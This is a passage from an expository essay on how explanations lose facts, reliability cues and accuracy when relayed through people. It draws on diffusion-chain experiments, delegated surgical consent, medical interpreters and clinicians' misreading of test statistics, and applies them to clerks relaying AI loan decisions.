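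The workers had also taken a quiz on the subject of each abstract. Among those who summarised the original, high scorers lost significantly fewer facts than low scorers. In the chains, knowledge made no significant difference to how many facts survived, although high scorers did keep more of the key phrases. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that knowledge helps people make sense of a difficult original, and that by the time somebody else has shortened it the errors are already in the text. That fits the German loan consultants, whose knowledge of lending could not tell them which inputs lay behind the phrase on the page. (A quiz for online workers is a crude measure of expertise, so real experts might recover somewhat more.)

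### Facts fade while the sense of danger carries on

People who pass on information in conversation do more than shorten it. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) recorded people in Germany talking to one another about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed. Almost none of them had heard of it. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes at a computer reading six articles on its benefits and harms. The researchers then shut down the computer and brought in a second person, and the two talked for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on. There were 15 chains, and the researchers left out anyone after the tenth person in each.

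The researchers broke the conversations into 61 claims and followed each one along the chains. In the chain they describe most closely, the first person mentioned 30 claims. The second person passed on 13 of them, and three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way also added seven claims of their own, and two of those were among the five in the last message. Relay loss measures only what happens to the original content, so it does not count false claims added to an explanation, even one that is otherwise passed on in full.

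Claims were most likely to disappear at the first two positions, after which the chance settled at about 20% per conversation. Bhabra's doctors showed the same early drop. The chance of a claim being distorted, or of a new one appearing, stayed roughly constant, and neither depended much on the kind of claim.

Messages in different chains also became less alike. At the first position, where everyone had just read the same six articles, 53% of the claims in one chain's message were missing from another's. By the tenth position, the figure was 87%. Two clerks reading the same page have far less to choose from, but they could still give different reasons to customers with identical refusals.

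The sense of danger survived much better than the claims did. The researchers marked each sentence as positive, negative or neutral about triclosan, and the positive sentences disappeared faster than the negative ones. According to the curves they fitted, the second person used about 51% as many positive sentences as the first and 65% as many negative ones. By the tenth person, the figures were 11% and 24%. People who thought the substance dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts, and people who were less worried tended to drop the alarming ones, though the correlation was weak (0.25).

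Listeners, in turn, moved towards the tone of what they heard. Moussaïd and colleagues describe the shift with a short equation:

New concern = old concern + s × (signal − old concern)

Concern runs from 0 (not dangerous) to 1 (extremely dangerous). The signal is the share of negative sentences among the message's negative and positive sentences. The influence factor, s, is 0 for someone who ignores the message and 1 for someone who adopts its tone completely. Its estimated value is 0.45, so a listener moves slightly less than halfway from their own view to the message's.

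A later experiment supplies real values for one step. Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, gave the same six articles to people whose average concern about triclosan was 0.26. The signal of the articles was 0.81. With s = 0.45, the equation gives

0.26 + 0.45 × (0.81 − 0.26) = 0.51

and the average these people actually reported afterwards was 0.50. This is closer than the original data would lead one to expect, because the line fitted through the first experiment's results ran 0.14 below the equation. Moussaïd and colleagues had measured people's starting concern by asking about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally, which may account for the gap.

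Each reader then wrote a message for another person. In these messages, 43% of the statements were negative and 13% were positive, giving a signal of about 0.77. By the equation, a recipient who also started at 0.26 would end up at 0.49, almost as worried as the person who read the articles.

### Does the danger grow?

In the triclosan conversations the negative share rose along the chain. The messages that Popovic and colleagues collected are less clear on this point. Negative statements went up from 36% in the articles to 43%, but positive ones went up too, from 9% to 13%, so the balance between them hardly moved. What people cut was the neutral background. The danger carried on at full strength after one retelling, but it did not grow. (This was the unstressed half of the sample. The other half had just been through a public speaking test, and the articles influenced them much less, with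 s at 0.23. That is poor evidence about a patient frightened by a test result, because the stress had nothing to do with the chemical, and Popovic and colleagues think that relevant stress might have the opposite effect.)

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, ran 14 chains of eight people who passed on written messages. Half the chains dealt with nuclear energy and half with food additives, and the opening articles on each subject contained 21 positive and 21 negative statements. At each step people left out 35% to 37% of the statements they had received. Messages about nuclear energy became more negative along the chain, but those about food additives did not do so significantly. The increase in negativity therefore seems to be stronger for subjects people already dread, such as a possible cancer, than for something like a bus detour.

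In half of the branches, the sixth person also read the original balanced articles. These people distorted 20% of the statements, compared with 61% for those who read only the previous message. But their messages about nuclear energy were still more negative than those at the start of the chain, and not significantly less negative than those of people who hadn't read the articles. With seven messages in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in tone, but it does suggest that correcting the facts may not reduce alarm.

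The largest study of this kind used news stories. According to Penn Today, Melumad, Meyer and Kim analysed data from 11,000 participants and found that people retelling a story select facts and add their own interpretations. The American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (2022) summarises the result as fewer factual details, more opinion and increasing negativity. The general pattern therefore holds across conversations, written messages and news, but the amount lost varies too much between experiments to apply a single figure to a bank or a clinic.

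### The first thing to go is how far to trust it

Bhabra's facts were all equally certain, but an AI result often comes with an indication of its reliability, such as an error rate or a confidence score. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) tested what happens to such indications after a single retelling. Their experiment is the closest to a clerk explaining an AI decision to a customer, because the information is retold only once.

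More than 5,000 people took part online. Some listened to spoken forecasts about house prices in a city and a retailer's revenue, then recorded a voice message passing them on. The researchers varied whether a forecast argued for a rise or a fall, and whether the speaker sounded reliable (for example, by citing respectable evidence) or unreliable (for example, by admitting they had no relevant credentials). Other people heard either the original or a retelling and answered questions about what the forecaster had predicted and how reliable the prediction was.

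Switching from a low forecast to a high one moved people's answers about the prediction by 1.37 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely answers vary) if they heard the originals and by 0.88 if they heard retellings, a loss of 34%. For reliability, the loss was 91%, with weak forecasts sounding better in retellings than they were and strong ones sounding worse. People who heard a retelling could still mostly tell what the forecaster had predicted, but they had almost no idea whether to believe it.

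Only about a third of the messages mentioned how reliable the forecast was. Even among the longest messages, which were about as long as the originals, fewer than 30% did. The researchers conclude that reliability did not come to mind while people were talking. When asked about it afterwards, the speakers answered about as well as people who had just heard the original. They also rated reliability and the prediction itself as equally important to pass on, and they had a financial incentive to retell the original accurately. In a further experiment, a reminder on the recording screen to cover both the prediction and its reliability removed the difference in how much of each was lost.

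For AI explanations, losing a warning about reliability is probably more serious than losing a reason or two. A nurse who relays "the software found nothing worrying" has passed on the result correctly. But if the screen also showed that the software had little data on cases like this one, the patient needed to hear that too, and the nurse is most likely to leave it out. Staff with professional training might do better than people recruited online. However, the online participants were told to pass on whatever mattered and were paid for doing it well, and most clerks can't count on having both such instructions and such an incentive.

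### Passing on a theory

A clerk may also pass on an idea of how the system works, such as "it doesn't like people who have just changed jobs". The closest experiments to this use a wheel that rolls down a one-metre track. Participants try to make it faster by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. They work in chains of five. Each person gets five tries, then passes two settings and their results to the next person. In some chains, they also pass on a short written theory that begins "The wheel covers the distance faster when...".

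In the first version, run in Lille, the wheels became much faster along the chain, but people's understanding of how they worked did not improve. Chains that passed on theories did not build faster wheels than chains that passed on only the settings. Speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and where the wheel's centre of mass lies, and many of the theories covered only one of these factors. People who inherited such a theory understood that factor better than people who inherited no theory, but understood the other worse, apparently because they stopped trying settings that would have revealed it.

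Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people and got a more hopeful result. Their wheels also became faster, and the theories became more accurate from the first person to the fourth, but less accurate with the fifth, who knew that nobody would read theirs. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but neither was associated with higher scores on a test of how the wheel works. Högberg and colleagues think that test measured the wrong skill. All 18 chains passed on theories, so the experiment can't show whether a chain without them would have done just as well.

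Participants in both cities could test the theory passed on to them by setting the weights and watching the wheel, but a loan consultant usually cannot change an applicant's overdrafts and run the model again. Without that check, the improvement seen in Gothenburg seems unlikely, and the narrowing seen in Lille could easily happen. A new clerk at the invented bank who learns from a colleague that "unstable financial situation" means overdrafts will be partly right about Ana and wrong about Ben.

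### When the chain has two or three people

At the German bank, the explanation passes between people once, from the consultant to the customer. In the traffic-light process that HIIG describes, it passes twice if an analyst decides a yellow case and leaves the clerk to give the reasons. An interpreter adds another handover, as does a customer who asks a relative for advice.

With so few links, the first handover matters most, and the experiments found heavy losses there. Bhabra's doctors kept 33% of the facts when they relied on speech. In the triclosan chain described above, the second person passed on 43% of what the first had said. Jagiello and Hills's participants, who could read the message they had received and write their own, kept 63% to 65% at each step. Results from long chains have little bearing on a bank counter. Moussaïd and colleagues, for instance, found that messages ended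 up strongly positive or strongly negative after 50 computer-simulated retellings, far more than a loan refusal goes through.

A clerk who reads the reasons from a screen is like the doctors with a printed sheet and need not remember anything. But a customer who leaves without a copy has to rely on their memory of the conversation. When they repeat the reasons to an adviser a week later, they do so by speech alone and from an older memory than any of the doctors had to use.

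A customer can ask questions, unlike Horta Ribeiro's online workers, but this may not prevent most of the loss. People in the triclosan experiment could ask as many questions as they liked and still lost most of the claims. A question also helps only if the other person has the answer. The doctors knew what a drug allergy was and why it mattered, but the loan consultant did not have that understanding of the reason on the page.

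## Medical consent obtained through junior staff and interpreters

Surgeons who delegate the task of obtaining consent usually give it to a junior doctor, who may never have seen the operation. But the surgeon who will perform it understands it, so research on delegated consent shows how well staff relay explanations when a colleague knows the answers.

### What a patient needs to hear

The General Medical Council sets professional standards for doctors in the UK. Under its *Decision making and consent* (2020), patients usually need to know the diagnosis, the likely course of the illness and the options for treating it, including doing nothing. For each option, they also need to know what it involves, what good and harm it might do, and how likely it is to work. Doctors should usually also mention any risk of serious harm, however unlikely.

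Consent guidance requires doctors to give patients information, most of which a junior doctor could read out from a leaflet. It also tells them to find out what matters to the particular patient and choose what to say accordingly. A slight risk of hoarseness, for example, matters more to a singer than to most people, and a doctor who has never heard of the risk won't think to ask what the patient does for a living.

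Answering patients' questions is even harder. Under the GMC guidance, doctors who can't answer a question must explain whether they are uncertain themselves or the matter is inherently uncertain, and they have to know the subject fairly well to tell which.

### Why surgeons delegate, and on what conditions

Consent to surgery usually takes two conversations, according to *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023). In the first, the surgeon and patient discuss the options and agree in principle to operate. In the second, somebody goes through the details of the procedure and the patient signs a form. Hospitals often give this second conversation to a junior doctor, which saves the surgeon's time and should leave the patient more time to decide. In practice, it often takes place on the morning of the operation. The paper considers whether a chatbot could take over this second conversation.

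Even the least experienced doctors obtain consent, including for serious operations. *Practice of the principle of right conduct in obtaining informed consents* reports an audit of 100 consent forms in which interns had obtained 38 of the consents, ten of them for major procedures under general anaesthetic.

The GMC allows delegation on certain conditions. The doctor in charge should first consider how complex the information is, how uncertain the outcome is, whom the patient already trusts, and whether anything about the case is unusual. The delegate must be suitably trained, know enough about the procedure, its benefits and harms, and the alternatives, and be able to discuss them with the patient. They must also feel competent to do it and agree to ask the doctor in charge or another suitable colleague for help if they need it. Delegates who lack the knowledge should say so.

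The doctor in charge remains responsible for making sure that the patient has received the necessary information and has consented before treatment starts. So the guidance tolerates gaps in a delegate's knowledge only because somebody else can fill them, and it makes that person check the result. (Some courts are stricter. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a neurosurgeon had to inform the patient personally.)

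### What junior doctors know and say

Alomar (2021), in *Confidence level, challenges, and obstacles faced by orthopedic residents*, surveyed 313 trainee orthopaedic surgeons at 44 centres in Saudi Arabia. Nearly all of them obtained consent often or always, and more than 90% could do so alone for every kind of operation. The survey asked which of seven elements they routinely covered:

- the illness and its likely course
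- the alternatives to surgery
- the operation and the surgical team
- the benefits
- the risks and complications
- what would happen without surgery
- answers to all the patient's questions

Only 4.2% of trainees covered all seven elements, and the most common number was three. Nearly all discussed the risks (96.2%) and the benefits (92.1%), and most described the operation and the team (85.9%). The 4.2% partly reflects the seventh element, since few doctors at any level can answer every question. But that element can't explain why so many trainees covered only three.

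When asked what made consent difficult, 86.3% of the trainees surveyed chose inadequate knowledge, with alternatives to surgery (73.5%) and risks (67.1%) as the main gaps. The gap in knowledge of risks is more worrying, because almost all of the trainees discussed risks with patients anyway. A trainee who doesn't know the alternatives can leave them out, and the patient may notice the omission, but a patient who hears a list of risks can't tell that the doctor is unsure of it.

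Even so, 77.3% rated their confidence in obtaining consent as good or adequate, partly because "adequate" in this survey included recognising difficult cases and seeking help with them. Only 33.9% felt confident about discussing all the elements.

Junior doctors may not actually seek help. *Valid consent in the acute hospital setting* (Zahra, Kobua and colleagues, 2025) reports valid responses from 57 junior doctors at a large Dublin hospital. A senior colleague had told 55 of them to discuss a planned procedure with a patient and obtain consent. None had a more senior doctor supervising the conversation, and only ten had seen or attended the procedure beforehand. Most nevertheless felt they had known enough to explain the risks (87%) and the alternatives (67%), though fewer felt able to answer any question the patient might ask (63%).

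The survey also asked what they would do if they did not know a procedure well enough. They gave 64 answers:

| What the doctor would do | Answers |
|---|---|
| Look the procedure up and carry on | 29 |
| Tell the supervisor they were not comfortable taking consent | 19 |
| Ask a senior colleague to help with the conversation | 13 |
| Carry on and hope for no questions they couldn't answer | 3 |

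Half of the answers therefore involved continuing without senior help. When these doctors needed more information, they most often used "any" online resource, well ahead of asking a senior colleague. Doctors who answer a survey about consent are probably more interested in the subject than those who don't, so actual practice could be worse.

Both studies rely on what doctors report about themselves. Allen and colleagues cite a similar survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% of whom had obtained consent without knowing enough about the risks. In these surveys, junior doctors often sought consent without knowing enough, but the results can't show how much of what patients hear is wrong.

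### Whether seniority makes a difference

If lack of knowledge is the problem, more senior doctors should do better, and *Practices of Informed Written Consent for Elective Urological Procedures* (Elsiddig and Hassan, 2024) seems to show that they do. Elsiddig and Hassan checked 42 consent forms at a military hospital in Sudan. Medical officers, the most junior doctors, had completed 10 of their 28 forms (36%). Registrars, who are more senior, had completed 8 of 12 (67%), and consultants, the senior specialists, both of their two.

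Elsiddig and Hassan call the link between rank and completeness significant, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Medical officers and registrars filled in 40 forms, of which 18 were complete. If rank made no difference, eight or more of the complete forms would be the registrars' about 7% of the time. Including equally unlikely results in the medical officers' favour raises the probability to about 9% (Fisher's exact test), and researchers conventionally want less than 5% before they rule out chance. Grouping the two consultants' forms with the registrars' lowers the figure to just under 5%, so the conclusion depends on how one groups those two forms.

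It is also unclear what "complete" means in the audit. It counts 20 forms as complete, but only 12 of all the forms recorded alternative treatments and only 10 recorded what would probably happen without the operation. At least half of the "complete" forms must therefore lack something that doctors should discuss under the GMC guidance, which the audit used as its standard.

A British survey found that junior doctors recorded more than their seniors. Sebastian, Wyld and Morgan (2023), in *Examining the variation in consent in general surgery*, gave 86 surgeons and trainees the same case, a 38-year-old woman with suspected appendicitis, and asked what they would write on the form for keyhole removal of the appendix. The number of risks ranged from 4 to 23, with an average of 11.3, and trainees listed about 3.6 more than consultants did. (The paper says "3.6 times more", but consultants would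 then have averaged fewer than four risks, and nobody listed fewer than four.)

A longer list of risks is not necessarily better. More than 80% of the most junior trainees warned of a stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties, compared with about 13% of consultants. In interviews, senior surgeons said they mention this risk only when something about the case makes it more likely, because it frightens patients who have little reason to worry about it. A trainee who can't yet judge which patients are at higher risk has good reason to warn everyone. Similarly, a clerk who can't tell which reason decided a case may read out all of them.

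But experience also made surgeons comfortable leaving things out. Consultants tended to omit complications they had never encountered, and one saw no point in mentioning a risk of 0.05%, although the GMC guidance sets no lower limit for serious harm. Another said that patients who suffer a bile duct injury die earlier and that surgeons know this but don't tell them. Only 14% of the whole sample mentioned antibiotics or other non-surgical treatment as an option, with no difference between grades. Trainees in Saudi Arabia said they left out alternatives because they lacked knowledge, but consultants in Britain, who presumably know that antibiotics are an option, also left out alternatives.

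Sharma, Adelowo and colleagues (2022), in *The Consent Process for Elective Hip and Knee Arthroplasty*, checked 70 handwritten consent forms for joint replacements at a British hospital against the risks listed by the national orthopaedic association. Consultants left out an average of 2.6 of the 13 risks for hips, and registrars left out 2.8. For knees, both left out an average of 3.8 of 12. No form was complete, and more than half of the hip forms did not mention pain. Sharma and colleagues conclude that lack of time and imperfect memory are more likely causes than lack of knowledge. That seems fair for a list of standard risks, which a registrar can learn by heart, but the forms can't show whether consultants or registrars would have answered patients' questions better.

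Hardly any research has compared how accurately delegates and operating surgeons inform patients. The studies above count items on forms or in questionnaires, so a doctor who wrote "infection" and then wrongly told the patient it almost never happens would be counted as having disclosed the risk. Sometimes the comparison is impossible because the operating surgeon obtained none of the consents. *An Audit of Preoperative Informed Consent in Surgical Patients* (Shafique, Saleem and colleagues, 2023) found this in all 50 cases it examined in Lahore. Only 12 of those patients had heard about the complications of their surgery.

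### What patients take in from doctors of different experience

Evidence about patients' understanding is almost as scarce, but one German study comes close to a fair test. In *The Influence of Anesthesiologist Gender and Experience on Risk Understanding*, Puskarevic, Ehrentraut and colleagues (2025) followed 275 patients in Bonn who each saw one of 94 anaesthetists before surgery. The clinic assigned patients to doctors by appointment schedule, so experienced doctors did not get easier patients. Each doctor recorded which of 15 risks they had explained, and the patients later answered questions about the risks.

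Anaesthetists with one to four years' experience explained about two more risks than those in their first year. But the number of risks patients recalled depended almost entirely on the patient rather than the anaesthetist. Older patients recalled slightly fewer. Patients who had taken an online course about the risks beforehand recalled about two more than the others when asked again two days later.

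The study measured recall loosely. The doctors reported explaining a median of nine risks, but immediately afterwards the patients "recalled" a median of 12, so some patients probably knew the extra risks already or guessed them. Such a test tends to hide differences between doctors, because patients can partly pass it without listening. The study also compared only anaesthetists, all of whom had at least started training in the field, and 39% of the patients had declined a detailed explanation. It therefore suggests that a year or two of extra experience makes little difference to what patients remember, but it can't show that a doctor who knew nothing about anaesthesia would do as well.

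### How much patients understand at best

Delegates' results look less bad when compared with those of doctors in general. Falagas and colleagues (2009), in *Informed consent*, reviewed research on patients' understanding published up to 2006. Patients showed adequate overall understanding in 6 of the 21 surgical studies that measured it, and adequate understanding of the risks in 5 of 14. These figures count studies, not patients, and each study set its own standard for "adequate". But they show that a patient's signature after a conversation with a doctor has often been weak evidence of understanding.

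Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies of people who had joined clinical trials. Understanding of the risks ranged from 7% of participants in a malaria vaccine trial in Mali to 100% of one group of Italian patients. The Italians could look up the answers in the consent document, while the other studies tested memory. Bhabra's doctors had a similar advantage with a printed sheet.

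Pietrzykowski and Smilowska argue that patients in ordinary care probably understand no more than these participants, because researchers tend to explain trials more thoroughly than clinicians explain treatment. This is plausible for risks and benefits. It is less convincing for the parts of a trial that participants understand least, such as placebos and the random choice of treatment, because someone having a hip replaced doesn't need to understand them.

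Patients often don't realise how little they have understood. In one reviewed study from Argentina, 51.4% of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high on a test. A doctor who asks "Do you understand?" will therefore hear "yes" from many people who don't. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study published in June 2026, still describes patients' recall as limited and their understanding as often overestimated.

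Consent forms written for a specific operation can improve patients' understanding, whoever explains the operation to them. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* summarises a British study of patients facing one of two orthopaedic operations. They scored 57% and 58% on understanding with the ordinary form, and 81% and 82% when they also had a form written for their operation. No one has shown nearly as large a gain from replacing a junior doctor with a senior one.

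Given these figures, if a customer leaves the bank knowing only half of the reasons for a refusal, the clerk's ignorance of the model may not be entirely to blame. The customer would probably have forgotten a good deal even if the model's developer had explained the decision.

### Interpreters

A medical interpreter passes on another person's words and doesn't have to know any medicine to do so. The doctor is normally present, and the interpreter repeats the words right after hearing them. These conditions should make relaying easier than in almost any other setting.

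*Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores, Abreu and colleagues, 2012) covers 57 recorded visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Some families had a professional interpreter, some had an untrained one, such as a relative or friend, and some had none. The researchers counted 1,884 errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% could have affected the child's care. A later review, *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, breaks the errors down by type.

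| | Professional | Ad hoc | No interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 20 | 27 | 10 |
| Share of errors with possible clinical consequences | 12% | 22% | 20% |
| Omissions | 41.9% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| Wrong or non-existent words | 13.6% | 31.6% | 35.9% |

The share of errors that could do harm was no lower with an untrained interpreter than with no interpreter. It was lower with professional interpreters, who also used wrong words much less often. But omissions made up over 40% of the professionals' errors, nearly as large a share as for untrained interpreters. Professional skill seems to prevent false additions better than it prevents omissions.

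Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, and 2% of their errors could have had consequences. Those with less training made a median of 33, and 12% of their errors could have had consequences. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of one potentially harmful error in every four visits for the better-trained group and about four in every visit for the other.

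Years of experience made no significant difference, possibly because interpreters seldom learn of their mistakes, since neither the doctor nor the family can follow both halves of the conversation. Similarly, a customer who is given the wrong reason for a loan refusal can't correct the clerk, who could repeat the mistake for years.

The result about training hours rests on 20 visits at most. The study did not randomly assign interpreters to more or less training, so people who complete long courses may have been better interpreters to begin with. The study also covered only Spanish, and the review *Primary Care Perceptions Among Spanish-Speaking Populations* cautions that the findings may not apply to families who speak other languages.

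Absolute error rates depend heavily on who interprets and who judges the errors. In an earlier study, from 2003, Flores and colleagues rated 63% of errors as potentially harmful. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, which examined untrained interpreters in an emergency department, put the figure at about 50%, mostly from mistranslation. Comparisons within a single study are therefore more trustworthy than any one percentage. That paper also advises hospitals that must use relatives to choose ones who don't live with the patient, because they add less. Relatives who live with the patient presumably add what they know, or think they know, the patient means. An experienced loan consultant may similarly add their own theory of what counts against applicants in the bank's model.

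According to *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment*, before certification standards for interpreters were introduced in the mid-1990s, 39% of US medical encounters with patients who spoke little English relied on ad hoc interpreters and 46% had no language help. Ad hoc interpreting has since declined as hospitals have learned more about its harms.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

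The loan consultants at the German bank would fail the GMC's conditions for delegates. They were trained in lending and could talk with customers, but they did not know enough about the tool to explain the reasons for its decisions. They also could not tell a refused customer which change would have led to an approval, which is the closest equivalent to an alternative treatment. The GMC would also expect them to say that they weren't equipped for the task.

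A junior doctor and a surgeon have learned the same anatomy and use the same words, so a short answer from the surgeon can fill a gap in the junior doctor's knowledge. Junior doctors' ignorance is also temporary, whereas a loan consultant can spend a whole career in the job without learning any more about how the model works. In the Dublin survey, only 3 of the 39 doctors in their first year after medical school had seen the procedure before obtaining consent for it, but 6 of the 17 with a year or two more experience had.

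Having somebody to ask helps less than it might seem, though, because the Dublin doctors more often looked things up than asked. Looking things up is a reasonable way to learn about removing an appendix, since textbooks and hospital websites describe the operation and its risks, but no published source explains why one bank's model refused one customer. A clerk who searches online for "unstable financial situation" will find only general advice about credit.

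Even if the clerk finds the right person to ask, that person may not know the answer. A surgeon can say why a patient needs an operation, but a developer may get different reasons for the same decision from two explanation methods. A clerk will therefore find it very hard to apply the GMC's distinction between personal and inherent uncertainty. When the clerk says "I don't know why it refused you", the developer might be able to explain the refusal, or nobody might. The customer needs to know which is true before deciding whether to press for an answer.

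Research on consent is a fairly good guide to how staff would relay an AI system's error rate, but a much weaker guide to how they would relay its reasons for a decision. Most of what a delegate tells a patient is true of the operation in general. The risk of infection after a hip replacement differs somewhat between patients, but a hospital can print the main facts once and use them for years. Similarly, a clinic could tell every patient how often its skin cancer software misses a cancer, and a nurse could pass that on about as well as a junior doctor passes on the risk of infection. But the reasons for refusing a customer differ from case to case, so no standard leaflet can contain them.

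The timing also differs, because a patient hears the explanation before the operation and can still refuse, ask for more time or insist on speaking to the surgeon, who has to make sure that the patient has the necessary information before starting. Bank customers usually hear it after the bank has turned them down, and they never meet whoever built the model. When a parent asks why their child needs a particular medicine, an interpreter can put the question to the doctor and translate the reply, but a clerk whose customer asks why their income counted against them has to answer alone.

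## Why people who do not understand a result can sound certain about it

A nurse can learn a screening program's error rates from a leaflet and repeat them correctly. But a patient whose scan the program has flagged will probably want to know how likely they are to be ill. Working that out requires combining the error rates with how common the illness is. People who skip that step often reach an answer that is far too high and see no reason to doubt it.

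### What a flag means

Suppose a clinic uses a program to screen 1,000 people, 10 of whom are ill. The program flags 9 of those 10, but it also flags 9% of the 990 healthy people, or about 89. So 9 of the 98 flagged people are ill, which means a flagged person has about a 9% chance of being ill. Gigerenzer (2011) uses these figures for mammograms, which are X-rays to screen for breast cancer, in *What are natural frequencies?*.

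Only one of the other 902 people is ill, so patients can trust a clear result far more than a flag. The meaning of a flag also depends on how common the illness is among the patients. If 300 of every 1,000 people at a specialist hospital were ill, the same program would flag 270 of them and 63 healthy people, and a flag would mean an 81% chance of illness. A nurse who moved from the clinic to the hospital could use the same leaflet, but would have to tell flagged patients something quite different.

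Gigerenzer asked 160 gynaecologists the mammogram question, with the same information in percentages. Sixty per cent answered that a woman who tests positive has an 80% to 90% chance of cancer, and 19% said the chance was 1%.

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people would therefore produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so a person who tests positive has roughly a 2% chance of having the disease. The median answer was 95%, which is the share of healthy people who test negative.

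They did little better with familiar cases. For a 45-year-old woman with no special risk of breast cancer, the median estimate after a positive mammogram was 50%, when the evidence supports 3% to 9%. After a negative one it was 5%, the same as before the test and at least a hundred times too high. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* found overestimates in every scenario given to 414 doctors in Istanbul.

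### What counsellors told a client

These surveys asked doctors for estimates, and a doctor who writes "95%" on a form might speak more carefully to a patient. To find out what staff tell clients, one of the researchers for *AIDS Counselling for Low-Risk Clients* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Ebert, 1998) visited 20 German health centres as a client and asked about the HIV test. He was 27, heterosexual and at low risk. Among 10,000 men like him, about one would have the virus and test positive, and about one without the virus would also test positive. A positive result therefore meant about a 50% chance of infection.

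Prinz, Feufel and colleagues repeated the exercise about 16 years later at 32 randomly chosen centres, two of which gave no usable answers (*What Counselors Tell Low-Risk Clients About HIV Test Performance*, 2015).

| | 1998 study | 2015 study |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of infection after a positive result | about 50% | about 96% |
| Counsellors who said false positives do not happen | 13 of 19 | 16 of 30 |
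| Counsellors who said a positive result makes infection certain | 10 of 18 | 18 of 30 |
| Average questions the client needed to ask about false positives | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Average questions the client needed to ask about what a positive result means | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Between the two studies, the first team sent its findings, with advice on explaining the test, to every counselling centre in Germany. Only one of the 30 counsellors in the second study gave a correct figure for the chance of infection. Those who promised certainty were much closer to the truth than those who had done so in the first study, but only because laboratories had better tests.

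Most of the counsellors in the first study were doctors, and several lectured the client knowledgeably about antibodies and routes of infection. They knew how the test worked but not how accurate it had been in practice, and some guessed its accuracy from how it worked. Five reasoned that laboratories eliminate all false positives by repeating every positive test. Eight others gave the same figure for how often the test detects the virus and how often a positive result is right, as if the two were the same. More than half of those who answered began with words such as "As I have already said".

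The same people could admit doubt when they noticed a gap in their knowledge. When asked how common HIV was among men like the client, 16 of the 20 said they were unsure or that nobody could know. When he asked what a positive result would mean, they thought they had already answered, so they replied quickly. He needed fewer follow-up questions on this point than on any other, although it was the one they most often got badly wrong.

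The centres' brochures would not have corrected them. The researchers examined 78, and none explained what a positive result means for somebody at low risk. A loan consultant with a one-page list of reasons is in a similar position, because nothing on the page shows that anything is missing.

### Good figures that answer the wrong question

Staff can also quote a true statistic as proof of something it doesn't show. If patients are diagnosed with cancer at 67, when they notice symptoms, and die at 70, their five-year survival rate is zero. If screening had found the cancer at 60 and they had still died at 70, the rate would have been 100%, though nobody would have lived any longer. Five-year survival can therefore rise greatly without any benefit to patients. A fall in deaths among everyone screened in a randomised trial is real evidence that screening helps.

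*Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 412 US primary care doctors about two imaginary screening tests. One test raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%, and 69% of the doctors said they would definitely recommend it. The other cut cancer deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people, and 23% said they would recommend it.

Some of this gap may come from the size of the numbers, since a doctor who understood both statistics might still find 0.4 deaths per 1,000 unimpressive. But the doctors made the same mistake without any numbers. When asked what proves that screening saves lives, 76% accepted better survival rates and 81% accepted lower death rates, a difference that could easily be chance. Almost half (47%) accepted finding more cancers as proof. A clinic could truthfully advertise that its new software finds more cancers, and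 many doctors would pass that on to patients as proof that it saves lives.

Part of the problem is how the figures are presented. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, doctors correctly interpreted a positive result in 10% of cases when given percentages, and in 46% when given counts of people, like those in the clinic example above. After one training session with such counts, 87% of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists could do the calculation. This was a large improvement, but it was measured straight after the lesson.

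### Feeling that one understands

People also misjudge how well they understand reasons, even though reasons involve no arithmetic. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to overrate how well they understand how things work. Volunteers rate their understanding of several items on a seven-point scale, write a detailed explanation of how some of them work, and then rate themselves again. The first ratings for zips, toilets and ballpoint pens average around the middle of the scale, the psychologist Steven Sloman tells Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone*. People rate themselves lower after trying to explain how the items work.

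A clerk may have repeated "unstable financial situation" to hundreds of customers without ever having to explain how the tool measures instability. The clerk's familiarity with the phrase could easily pass for an understanding of that measurement until a customer asks about it.

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments that cast doubt on the usual account of the illusion, which is that writing an explanation exposes particular gaps in people's knowledge. People who tried to explain how a zip works then also reported knowing less about how snow forms, which they could not have learned from finding gaps in their knowledge of zips. Failing to explain something may make people humbler in general, or just more careful with rating scales. Either way, they lower their initial ratings.

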